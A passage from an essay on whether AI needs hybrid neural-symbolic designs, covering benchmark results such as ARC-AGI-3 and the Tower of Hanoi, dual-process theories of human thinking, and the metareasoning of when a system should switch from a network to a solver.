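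Newer models need less help to score well. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100% in the same setups. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the notes-only setup, at 81.2%.

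ARC Prize noticed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of its world, though he cautioned that nobody knew how robust the ability was. His claim to vindication is fair, since he has campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. But the network writes and reads the shorthand itself, like a person's notes, and OpenAI did not have to attach a separate reasoning program. Astra is therefore better evidence that intelligence needs symbols than that it needs a hybrid system.

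### The Tower of Hanoi

Sceptics have often pointed to simple tasks that networks fail at. The best-known recent case comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that get longer without getting conceptually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of discs: move all but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the others on top of it.

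The models did well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs but failed almost completely by ten. Two other findings suggested that carelessness was not the only cause. Near the point of failure, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers put the method in the prompt. Marcus asked whether this was a knockout blow for language models and noted that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with classical AI in 1957.

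With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all of them right (0.999 to the power of 1,023). With fifteen discs, or 32,767 moves, it has almost no chance. A small, steady rate of error can therefore make the score collapse suddenly, so a collapse doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. However, this doesn't explain why the models wrote less.

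Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Claude Opus as co-author. It pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, so the models could not have passed them. It also reported that several models easily solved the fifteen-disc tower when asked for a program that prints the moves instead of the moves themselves. Lawsen later said that the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but these two points hold up. A model that can write the program knows the rule. It just couldn't carry out the rule thousands of times without a mistake, and people also use machines for that kind of work.

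In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a language model can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was unremarkable by then. Each call to the model handled a single move. The model answered the same question several times, until one answer led the others by a set number of votes.

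This kind of voting works very well if mistakes are independent. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer. The chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is 1 / (1 + 99ᵏ). With a required lead of three votes, that chance is about one in a million, which is still too high for a million moves. With a required lead of four, it is about one in 96 million, and the whole run succeeds about 99% of the time.

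The model worked out every move, so the Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence that a model can't follow a rule. A defender of hybrids could correctly reply that ordinary software divided up the task and counted the votes, and that the prompt contained the strategy. An ordinary program would also have solved the puzzle in seconds at almost no cost, which is a good reason to give a model a computer.

### Easy questions and missing rules

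If models fail because of slips rather than missing rules, they should also fail on some easy questions. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it and its close variants right on every try.

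The drop from 97% means that the models usually get at least a tenth of the exam's questions right but sometimes get them wrong. If each model had always failed the same 3% of the questions and always got the rest right, its score would have stayed at 97%. A correct symbolic program, by contrast, gives the right answer to every variant of a question, and a faulty one makes the same mistake each time.

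Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with questions in text. This weakens the apparent case for adding a rule-based part, because rules are of little use to a model that has misread a picture and will apply them to the wrong facts. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) similarly argues that perception matters more than planning in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

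The lack of a rule-based part could explain at most about a quarter of the errors, and some of those will have other causes, such as a misunderstood question. Even these would matter in a job where no error is acceptable, but most of the improvement on the exam would have to come from better vision.

### Sutton's argument and the place of search

Much of this fits what Richard Sutton wrote in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that general methods that can use ever more computing power work better in the long run. He named two such methods, search and learning.

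The history of the ARC-AGI contests fits this quite well. AlexNot's hand-written pattern matchers gave it a respectable score for almost no money, but within the year, systems built on stronger language models scored far higher. In the first round of prizes for ARC-AGI-3, one winning entry had a good deal of extra machinery around its language model, but ARC Prize (2026) noted that its best run used a setting that turned all that machinery off.

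Built-in structure still helps when data is scarce. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao told Scientific American about a system that answers questions about scenes, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A system that used a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to reason about them needed only 70,000, and it still reached 92% with 7,000. This approach could help a robot maker who has only 7,000 examples today. Sutton could accept that, since his claim is about what happens as data and computing power keep growing.

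Critics of Sutton's essay also argue that search is itself symbolic, which is a more awkward objection for his followers. A chess program that searches through legal moves applies explicit rules to discrete symbols. The critics cite Stockfish, the best chess program, which still depends on such a search.

The value of search is easy to measure in games because researchers can switch it off without changing the network. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports this test for AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself. The full system reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and its network alone reached 3,055. Elo predicts results from the gap between two ratings, and by that measure the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

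Learning can replace some search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves. The network picked its moves without looking ahead and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. It was still weaker than Stockfish, which had used search to produce the evaluations in the network's training data.

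These results hardly conflict with what Sutton wrote, though they would if he had opposed everything symbolic. He listed search as one of the two methods that win, and he advised against relying on human knowledge of the subject. Stockfish's history supports that advice. Its developers spent years refining hand-written formulas for judging a position. They added a neural network in 2020, and by early 2024 they had removed the formulas altogether and kept the search.

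## Whether human thinking comes in two kinds

Another argument for hybrids comes from psychology. According to dual-process theory, human thinking comes in two kinds, one fast and effortless, the other slow and effortful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made their names, System 1 and System 2, famous in his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. An educated adult can halve $100 without effort but has to work out 17% of $340. Some researchers liken System 1 to a neural network and System 2 to a symbolic system, and conclude that machines need both.

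### What makes a process one kind or the other

The psychologist Steven Sloman stated the theory in almost the same terms as the AI debate. In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996), he described an associative system, which works by similarity and by what tends to occur together, and a rule-based system, which works on symbolic structures with variables. Both systems can work on the same problem at once and reach different answers.

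One of Sloman's main examples concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Researchers ask people which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Between 80% and 90% choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Many accept this once someone explains it, but still feel that their first answer was right. Sloman took this as a sign that people reason with two systems.

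Over the years psychologists drew more and more contrasts between the two kinds of thinking. They described System 1 as unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, and System 2 as conscious, controlled and logical. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013), who had both helped to develop the theory, counted only a few features as defining. The others often go with one kind of process but don't have to.

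| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Runs by itself once something triggers it; needs no working memory | Needs working memory; can keep suppositions apart from beliefs |
| Features that often go with it | Fast, parallel, unconscious, associative, biased | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, correct |

Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Cognitive decoupling, Stanovich's term for keeping suppositions apart from beliefs, allows someone to imagine that she has sold her house without coming to believe it.

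Evans and Stanovich also gave up the names System 1 and System 2, because they think many different systems in the brain produce Type 1 processes. These include emotional reactions, learned associations, and rules people have practised until they apply them automatically, so a process can follow a rule and still be Type 1. They think either type can produce right or wrong answers, and that speed alone doesn't show which type produced an answer. In Sloman's theory the two run side by side and compete, whereas Evans and Stanovich think Type 1 supplies a default answer and Type 2 sometimes intervenes.

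### Two trays of marbles, and a bat and a ball

Much of the evidence comes from problems in which a quick answer is tempting but wrong. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes one with two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. You draw one marble without looking and win a prize if it is red. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one. People often choose the large tray because nine red marbles seem better than one.

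In the other famous problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

x + (x + 1) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

and the ball costs 5 cents.

The traditional explanation is that intuition supplies the wrong answer, only slow thinking can supply the right one, and most people avoid the effort and keep their first answer. If so, people who get the answer right should take longer, and fewer people should get it right when they are in a hurry or have something else on their minds. Early studies generally found both.

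Evans and Stanovich put more weight on experiments in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In one series, 71% of people accepted this invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 56% accepted a valid argument of a similar form, whose conclusion was that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. People evidently respond to both the logic and their beliefs. Under time pressure, or with something else to remember, they follow logic less and belief more. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, which should have reduced the effect of their beliefs too.

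### How much slow thinking helps

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) reports one of the largest studies of such problems, with 1,706 people. Each person answered twelve questions of six kinds, including Linda and the marbles. The researchers told some participants to give the first answer that came to mind and others to reflect deeply, and let a control group answer as they liked. The fast group got 52.2% right, the control group 58.9% and the slow group 61.6%.

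De Neys cites the drop from 62% to 52% as an effect of experimental constraints. But these participants were given only written instructions, with no deadline and nothing to memorise, so some of the fast group may have reflected anyway. Most of the difference still seems to have come from telling people to hurry. Telling them to slow down added less than three points, and Lawson and colleagues call the evidence for that benefit equivocal.

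Reflection can help only people who know the relevant rule. To find out who knew it, the researchers had asked everyone plainer questions at least a day earlier. One was whether a woman's car is most likely to be green, to have Bluetooth speakers, or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Nothing about the woman makes the combination tempting, so anyone who ranked it as least likely probably had some grasp of the rule. People who answered the plain questions correctly also did better on problems that used the same rule but had a tempting wrong answer.

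### Right answers at the first attempt

A more direct method is the two-response experiment. People first have to answer at once, usually against a deadline, while memorising something, or both. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like to answer. De Neys reports that in most of these experiments, the people who ended with the right answer had typically given it the first time. The traditional account predicts that people who finish with 5 cents started with 10 cents. Reflection does correct some wrong answers in this way, but this is less common.

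The same happens with moral problems. People who decide after reflection that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five usually gave the same answer immediately, although many psychologists had attributed that judgement to slow thinking.

A small pilot study by Lawson and colleagues went the other way. Of 88 people who answered the bat-and-ball problem twice, 8 were right at first and 28 after reflection, so at least 20 of the 28 had corrected a mistake. In a separate group asked only for a fast answer, 22% were right, compared with 9% of the first answers from people who knew they would get another try. Perhaps some people put less effort into an answer they can change. In the main study, the accuracy of people who answered every question twice rose only from 50.6% to 59.0%, so the bat-and-ball problem may also depend on reflection more than most problems do.

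Conflict-detection experiments study people who get the answer wrong. Researchers compare the original marble problem with a version in which the large tray has 11 red marbles instead of 9. The large tray then has both more red marbles and the better chance, so the tempting answer is also the right one. People who wrongly choose the large tray in the original problem tend to take longer and feel less sure than people given the changed version. They seem to notice that something is wrong, even when a deadline or memory task leaves them little chance to reflect. A few studies have not found this effect.

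De Neys concludes that intuition often produces answers that psychologists had credited to slow thinking. He criticises the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers, and says that his criticism applies equally to theories with one kind of process and theories with two. He does not conclude that there is only one kind of thinking. Evans and Stanovich can accept much of his argument, since someone who has practised comparing ratios may do it automatically.

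Defenders of the assumption can reply that people did a little slow thinking before giving their first answer. De Neys admits that no experiment can exclude this, because the theory doesn't specify how short a deadline, or how hard a memory task, would make slow thinking impossible. But shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks have usually left the results unchanged. The early evidence for the traditional account also came from experiments with deadlines and memory tasks, so anyone who distrusts these methods must reject that evidence too.

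In *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, the philosopher Aliya Dewey defends a weaker version of the assumption. She distinguishes producing an answer from choosing it. A person might intuitively think of both 10 cents and 5 cents, and be more likely to choose 5 cents if they reflect.

Low, Butterfill and Michael, in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, think that even the stronger version holds in one area, tracking what others believe. In a typical experiment, a child watches somebody who doesn't know that an object has been moved. Three-year-olds look towards the place where that person will mistakenly search, but when asked where the person will search, they name the wrong place. When the person is mistaken about which object is which, rather than where an object is, even adults look in the wrong direction, while spoken answers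 still improve with age. Low and colleagues infer that the fast process can't produce some answers that the slow one can. This is good evidence for two processes in that area, though it compares eye movements with speech, whereas De Neys relies on experiments in which people give the same kind of answer twice.

### The case against two kinds

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul published one of the most detailed critiques of two-system theories in 2009. In *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) summarise three of its objections. First, speed and effort vary by degrees, so there is no natural line between fast and slow. Second, the supposed features of each system don't reliably occur together. Third, nobody has shown that the two systems can operate independently. They add to the second objection that six either-or contrasts allow 2⁶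 = 64 combinations of features, and people would show only two of these if the features always went together.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) criticise a similar division in *The Mythical Number Two*. It sorts mental processes into those that are intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and those that are none of these. Skilled typing fits neither group, because a typist types on purpose and can stop whenever she likes, but hardly has to think about the keys. Melnikoff and Bargh conclude that the division lacks evidence and is internally inconsistent.

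In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson replied that contemporary theorists had already rejected the view under attack. Evans and Stanovich had made the same point five years earlier. They need only one feature that truly separates the types, and they propose the use of working memory. Differences of degree don't undermine the distinction, on their view, because people who reflect carelessly are still reflecting. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves a much more modest theory than the popular one, since a quick, biased or unconscious answer is no longer enough to show that Type 1 produced it.

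Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, often the same ones. Someone might guess that the tennis player whose name she recognises will win, either without thinking or as a deliberate strategy. At Wimbledon, this rule predicted winners about as well as the official rankings. They also cite a visual illusion in which dots shaded at the top look hollow and dots shaded at the bottom look like bumps, as if the brain applied the rule that light comes from above.

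The illusion is a weak example, though, because of a distinction Kruglanski and Gigerenzer themselves draw between conforming to a rule and following one. A falling apple conforms to Newton's laws without representing them, while a person who gets up when the alarm rings follows a rule she has in mind. They say that judgements follow rules in this stronger sense. But a network of neurons could respond correctly to shading without representing any rule about light, just as a trained network can copy digits using only its weights.

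Evans and Stanovich accept that rules can describe both kinds of thinking, but reply that this has no bearing on whether two different mechanisms are at work. A critic could still say that people have one mechanism with easy and hard rules, and use the easy ones when they are rushed. Evans and Stanovich object that people who get a problem right can usually explain their reasoning, while nobody explains a wrong answer by saying that they went with what they believed. They also cite brain scans in which different areas are active when people follow logic and when they follow belief. In *Do Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Rely On Two Distinct Neural Systems?*, Mega, Gigerenzer and Volz (2015) report evidence against separate systems, based on a study of how people judge faces.

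Sloman's version also needs a clear line between association and rule, and Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) argue in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* that he never drew one. They also doubt that the Linda problem reveals two systems. About 30% to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, and on that reading the popular answer needn't be a mistake.

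### One network for fast and slow decisions

Hahn and Chater (1998) suspected that rule-based and similarity-based theories were too broad for any experiment to decide between them. They suggested that testing particular models might be the best researchers could do. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested particular models with 128 people, who each made 60 choices between two imaginary shares. Four experts had rated each share as good or bad, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right before.

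In one of the tasks, the four experts had been right 87%, 87%, 76% and 60% of the time. The first recommended both shares, the second recommended only share A, and the other two recommended only share B. Someone who counts recommendations will choose B, by three to two. Someone who trusts the best expert who prefers one share to the other will choose A. A third method is to weight each expert by how far their accuracy exceeds 50%. The second expert counts for 0.37 and the last two for 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36, so A wins narrowly.

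Forst and Glöckner compared these step-by-step rules with a small connectionist network that has a unit for each expert and each share. Activity passes back and forth between the units until it settles, and the network chooses the share whose unit is more active. The network takes more rounds to settle when the evidence is mixed, so it predicts slower decisions in those cases. The weighting rule takes the same number of steps for every task, so it predicts no difference in speed.

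The researchers told half the people to decide intuitively and quickly, and the other half to take their time and reflect. Reflection raised the average time from 5.6 to 9.2 seconds and the share of correct choices from 87% to 91%. But it didn't make people more likely to use step-by-step rules. The network best explained the choices, times and confidence of 59% of people, the weighting rule was best for 28%, and simpler rules were best for the remaining 13%. The network predicted choices even more accurately for those who reflected.

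This is evidence that slow thinking can be more of the same process rather than a switch to symbolic rules. The result may not extend far beyond this kind of task, in which people only had to weigh evidence already on the screen. The bat-and-ball problem requires people to work something out, and Forst and Glöckner say that their results don't count against a separate process for such work.

### From two kinds of thinking to two kinds of machine part

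The argument for hybrid machines is that humans think in two ways, which correspond to neural and symbolic processing, so machines need both. Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist who has built hybrids since the 1990s, makes a careful version of this argument in *Dual-process theories, cognitive architectures, and hybrid neural-symbolic models*. He thinks that many of the ways to join networks and symbols look arbitrary or suit only one task, and that the structure of the human mind offers a principled choice. His system, Clarion, uses neural networks for implicit knowledge and symbols for explicit knowledge. Sun suggests that people have both kinds of knowledge because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

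The claim that human thinking comes in two kinds is defensible if it means only that some thinking needs working memory and some doesn't. The further claim that these kinds correspond to neural and symbolic processing is much weaker, because the brain does all its thinking with neurons, including slow thinking such as solving the bat-and-ball problem with algebra. Brain scans that show different areas at work don't change this, because all of those areas consist of neurons.

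A defender of hybrids could answer that neurons might implement a symbolic system only in slow thinking (System 2), but the classic arguments for symbols in the mind don't fit that division. Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought neurons might implement such a system, used understanding sentences as their main example. People understand "John loves the girl" in a moment, without effort, so if this requires symbols, fast thinking is symbolic too. Marcus credited seven-month-old babies with using variables, and they presumably didn't work out the pattern by careful reflection either.

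Machines don't fit it any better:

| | Neural network | Symbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Recognises a handwritten digit | A pocket calculator multiplies two numbers |
| Slow | A reasoning model writes out thousands of steps | A chess program searches through millions of positions |

In 1990, Geoffrey Hinton described a neural network that could make both intuitive and rational inferences. According to Gigerenzer and Regier, he treated an intuitive inference as the network settling once, and a rational one as the same network settling several times, with different things filling the roles each time. Reasoning models also work through a problem in steps, though by a different method, and they can return to what they have written, much as a person uses working memory or a sheet of paper. Sun himself points out that intuition can be slow and that explicit thinking is not always slower.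 Evans and Stanovich list "rule-based" among the features that tend to accompany Type 2 thinking but don't define it, so their theory doesn't establish the correspondence between Type 2 thinking and symbolic rules that the argument needs.

Even if people did have a neural part and a symbolic part, machines might not need both. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and tire of long calculations. Computers have neither problem, so a design that suits a brain may not suit a computer. Sun regards dual-process theory as a fundamental requirement for models meant to be true to human psychology, but he accepts that people who only want useful applications may have other priorities. He offers them a practical reason to build machines that work more like people, which is that such machines may be easier to understand.

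Dual-process theory is more useful on the question of control. Henry Kautz, who drew up the six hybrid designs, has also referred to Kahneman's two systems, and De Neys has proposed a model of how people move from intuition to reflection. The same choice arises in a single reasoning model that can answer at once or write for an hour.

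## What a decision to switch involves and how to judge it

Designs for switching between methods differ in which part makes the decision, whether experience can change how it decides, what information it uses and when it decides. These four features are largely independent, so two systems described as "thinking fast and slow" may have little else in common.

### Four features of a switching decision

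In a model such as o3, the network decides when to switch, because it writes the request that runs Python. The symbolic part can decide instead. For example, a route planner might search with A* and call a network for a guess after examining 10,000 cells. A separate arbiter can also decide, as in SOFAI, a research system whose controller chooses between fast and slow solvers.

The decision to switch can be fixed or learned. It can depend on a feature of the problem, such as the length of the numbers to multiply, on a confidence score, or on the result of checking an answer. Behavioural Insights Ltd's *Augment AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), a consultancy's proposal for bringing psychology into AI design, divides this information into internal cues, such as a conflict between several quick answers, and external cues, such as the importance of the task or the time available.

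The information a controller can use depends partly on when it decides. Before a first attempt, it has only the problem. During the attempt, it can also use the unfinished work, and afterwards it can check a complete answer. Waiting gives the controller more information, but the system then spends computation on the first attempt even if it discards the result.

| | Who decides | Fixed or learned | What it uses | When |
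|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM | Ordinary code around both parts | Fixed | Whether the translation runs | After the translation |
| Warehouse robot, first version | Ordinary code around both parts | Fixed | A collision check | After the network's route |
| Warehouse robot, second version | A separate arbiter | Learned | The floor layout | Before any attempt |
| o3 with Python | The network | Learned | The problem and its reasoning so far | Before or during an attempt |

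### Learned does not mean neural

A decision to switch can combine a fixed symbolic rule with a confidence score from a trained neural network. For example, the rule might be "if the network's confidence is below 0.78, call the solver". If an engineer retrains the network, different problems will go to the solver even though the rule stays the same.

Explicit rules can also have learned priorities. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking, stores its skills as if-then rules. When several rules apply, it favours those with a high P × G − C, where G is the value of reaching the goal, P is the rule's estimated chance of success and C is its estimated cost. The rules are symbolic, but ACT-R learns P and C from experience, according to *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017).

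When a learned controller beats a fixed one, the advantage may come from learning, so the result is not evidence that neural networks make better controllers than symbolic programs. To test that, researchers would have to compare a neural and a symbolic controller that both learn from the same experience.

### The best method for each problem

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the algorithm selection problem. Given a set of problems, several algorithms and a measure of performance, the task is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to pick the algorithm that will do best on it. Practical methods took decades to appear.

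In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between logic solvers, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 problems. Choosing the right solver for each problem would have raised this to 92%, or about 45 more problems, without improving any of the solvers. All of these solvers are symbolic, so a system can need a good controller even if it has no neural network.

Rice's problem leaves open what to measure. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied a general standard in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit. The benefit is that the system may make a better decision, and the cost is mostly time. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of computation:

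value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

A system should keep computing while some computation has positive value, and act once none does. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases in which computing is pointless: when the loss from it outweighs the gain, and when it can't change what the system does. For example, a driver who will take the motorway regardless has no reason to check the traffic on the back roads.

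Russell and Wefald's standard applies easily to Rice's problem. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014), which Russell co-authored, treats choosing an algorithm as a special case of choosing computations.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has already answered a question, and the system can either keep that answer or call a solver. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none. The solver is right 98% of the time and running it takes away 2 points, so switching to it earns 0.98 × 10 − 2 = 7.8 points on average. Keeping the network's answer earns, on average, 10 points times the probability that it is right.

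| Network's chance of being right | Value of keeping its answer | Value of switching | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.78 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 7.8 | −0.7 |

The break-even point is 0.78. In general, if the network is right with probability p, the solver is right with probability q, a right answer is worth V and the solver costs C, then switching pays when

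q × V − C > p × V, or p < q − C/V

The break-even point depends on V, the value of a right answer. If V is 100, the break-even point rises to 0.96, so the system should call the solver unless the network is almost certain. If V is only 2, calling the solver cancels out the full value of a right answer, so the system should never call it. A fixed threshold of 0.78 is therefore right for only one value of V. Behavioural Insights Ltd suggests training a controller to maximise the usefulness of the answer minus λ times the computation used, with λ depending on how critical the task is.

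Suppose a free and perfect check can tell whether the network's answer is right, and the solver is still right 98% of the time on the problems the network gets wrong. The system keeps the network's right answers and calls the solver for the rest. When the network is right 70% of the time, this approach is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.8 = 9.34 per question, compared with 7.8 for the best choice without a check. The check therefore adds up to 1.54 per question, and it would not be worth running if using it subtracted more than that.

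C can include more than time and computing power. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's standard to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A tool may both return information and click on something, and even checking a program's current state may require an action. If an action is hard to undo, its possible consequences also belong in C.

### When the confidence score is wrong

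This assumes that p is the network's real chance of being right, but a controller usually has only the confidence the network reports. Suppose the network reports 0.85 but is right only 70% of the time. The controller compares 8.5 with 7.8 and keeps the network's answer. That answer is really worth 7.0, so the system loses 0.8 each time by not switching. Over 1,000 such questions, it gives about 300 wrong answers, while the solver would have given about 20.

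The rule has worked as the designer intended, and a learned controller that relied on the same score would make the same mistake. Underconfidence also does harm. If the network reports 0.70 but is right 85% of the time, the system calls the solver needlessly and loses 0.7 per question. But poor calibration matters only if it moves the score across the break-even point. For example, a network that reports 0.75 but is right 70% of the time is overconfident, yet the controller still makes the right choice.

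An engineer can correct a consistent error in reported confidence by keeping records. If answers with a reported confidence of 0.85 have been right 70% of the time, the controller can use 0.70 instead. This works as long as new problems resemble the old ones. The maze network succeeds on 80% of familiar mazes but only 5% of empty grids. A controller using its record on familiar mazes would calculate an expected value of 8.0 for the network on an empty grid, choose it over the solver's 7.8, and get 0.5 on average.

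The network's confidence score also has to distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose the network is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% of the time on the other half, but its confidence score is 0.80 for all of them. The score is perfectly calibrated, since the network is right 80% of the time overall, but the controller never switches and averages 8.0 per question. If the scores were 0.95 and 0.65 instead, the controller would keep the network's answers on the first half, switch on the second, and average (9.5 + 7.8) / 2 = 8.65.

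The estimate of the solver's accuracy can also be wrong, especially if a language model has to translate each question for it. If the solver in this example were right only 85% of the time, as GPT-5's answers were when they passed Lean's checks, the break-even point would fall to 0.65. Switching at 0.70 would then lose 0.5 instead of gaining 0.8.

### Thinking about whether to think

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation. Suppose the network gets 70% of one half of the questions right and 85% of the other half, and a controller can tell which half a question belongs to. Always keeping the network's answer is worth 7.75 per question, always switching is worth 7.8, and choosing correctly each time is worth 8.15, so the controller adds at most 0.35 over always switching. If each of its decisions uses computation worth 0.5, the system would do better without it. Behavioural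 Insights Ltd also warns against controllers that spend too much computation deciding where to send each query, and quotes a critic who compares them to a "middle manager".

A second controller could decide when the first is worth consulting, but it would also take time and computation. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with saving for retirement. D₀ is the basic problem of how much to save this year. D₁ adds the choice of how to think about D₀, such as by using a rule of thumb or a detailed forecast. D₂ adds the choice of how to pick a way of thinking, and the series continues without end. Each step seems to improve on the one before for the same reason, so there is no obvious place to stop.

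Some theorists try to follow the series to its end. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain assumptions, the series of problems converges to a limit that includes every option at every level, from which a rational agent would choose the best. Philippe Mongin looked for a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that people and machines with limited time do not face infinitely long series of problems, and that each further level takes more work to solve while adding less. He also notes that Mongin's solution exists only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the facts are, which is usually a bad way to decide.

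Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and taking an option that is good enough. People do something like this, but it doesn't fully answer the regress, because someone who books the first hotel room under $150 still has to settle on $150 somehow, and could deliberate about that too.

Thorstad judges each level separately. An action is rational if it is the best action, and a way of thinking is rational if it is the best one after counting the time and effort it takes. Nobody has to solve all the levels together, and at most levels it is best to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation would never be worth the effort. A person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem has made a mistake, but may still have been right not to double-check, because double-checking every quick answer would take too long. Similarly, a good controller that keeps answers with an 85% chance of being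 right will let through about 15 wrong ones in every 100, so one wrong answer is poor evidence against it.

This removes the paradox, but an engineer still needs to know how much effort a controller should spend. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, address that by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. They observe that choosing the best computations for each decision is often harder than the original problem. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. The time the controller uses counts against the program, so an elaborate controller lowers the program's score unless its benefit outweighs that time. In the example with two kinds of question, the designer can compare 7.75, 7.8 and 8.15 in advance, and the running program only has to compare a number with 0.78.

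A best program must exist, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs, as Russell (2017) points out in *Defining Intelligence*. Finding that program is harder, but Russell and Subramanian did so for a simple class of machines, using automated mail sorting as their example.

Most systems have to use approximations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that some control over computation can work better than either no control or an attempt at perfect control. A common shortcut is to consider only the immediate benefit of the next step. This can fail when several steps are useful only in combination. Suppose the solver in the worked example takes two steps, each subtracting 1 from the net gain, and the first produces nothing useful by itself. A controller that looks one step ahead will calculate a loss of 1 and never start the solver. At a confidence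 of 0.70, it misses a gain of 0.8.

### Learning what thinking is worth

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that the mind avoids the regress by learning the value of a way of thinking instead of calculating it afresh each time. In their model, a person notices some features of a problem and uses them to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights change with experience. The person then compares the strategies by

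predicted reward − (value of time × predicted time)

Suppose careful thinking is likely to earn 10 points in 4 seconds and a quick guess 8 points in 1 second. If each second is worth 1 point, because there are plenty of other points to win, guessing is better, with a net value of 7 points against 6. If each second is worth only 0.2 points, thinking is better, with 9.2 against 7.8. Once someone has learned the weights, the comparison takes very little work. Lieder and Griffiths note that a small neural network could do it, and estimate that the brain might need only a fraction of a second.

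They tested the model by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, which is quick if the list is short or nearly sorted. Merge sort combines small sorted lists into larger ones, and is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After practising on lists of up to 32 numbers, the participants said which method they would use for each of 18 new lists, some of them twice as long. They knew they would have to sort one of these lists by the method they had chosen.

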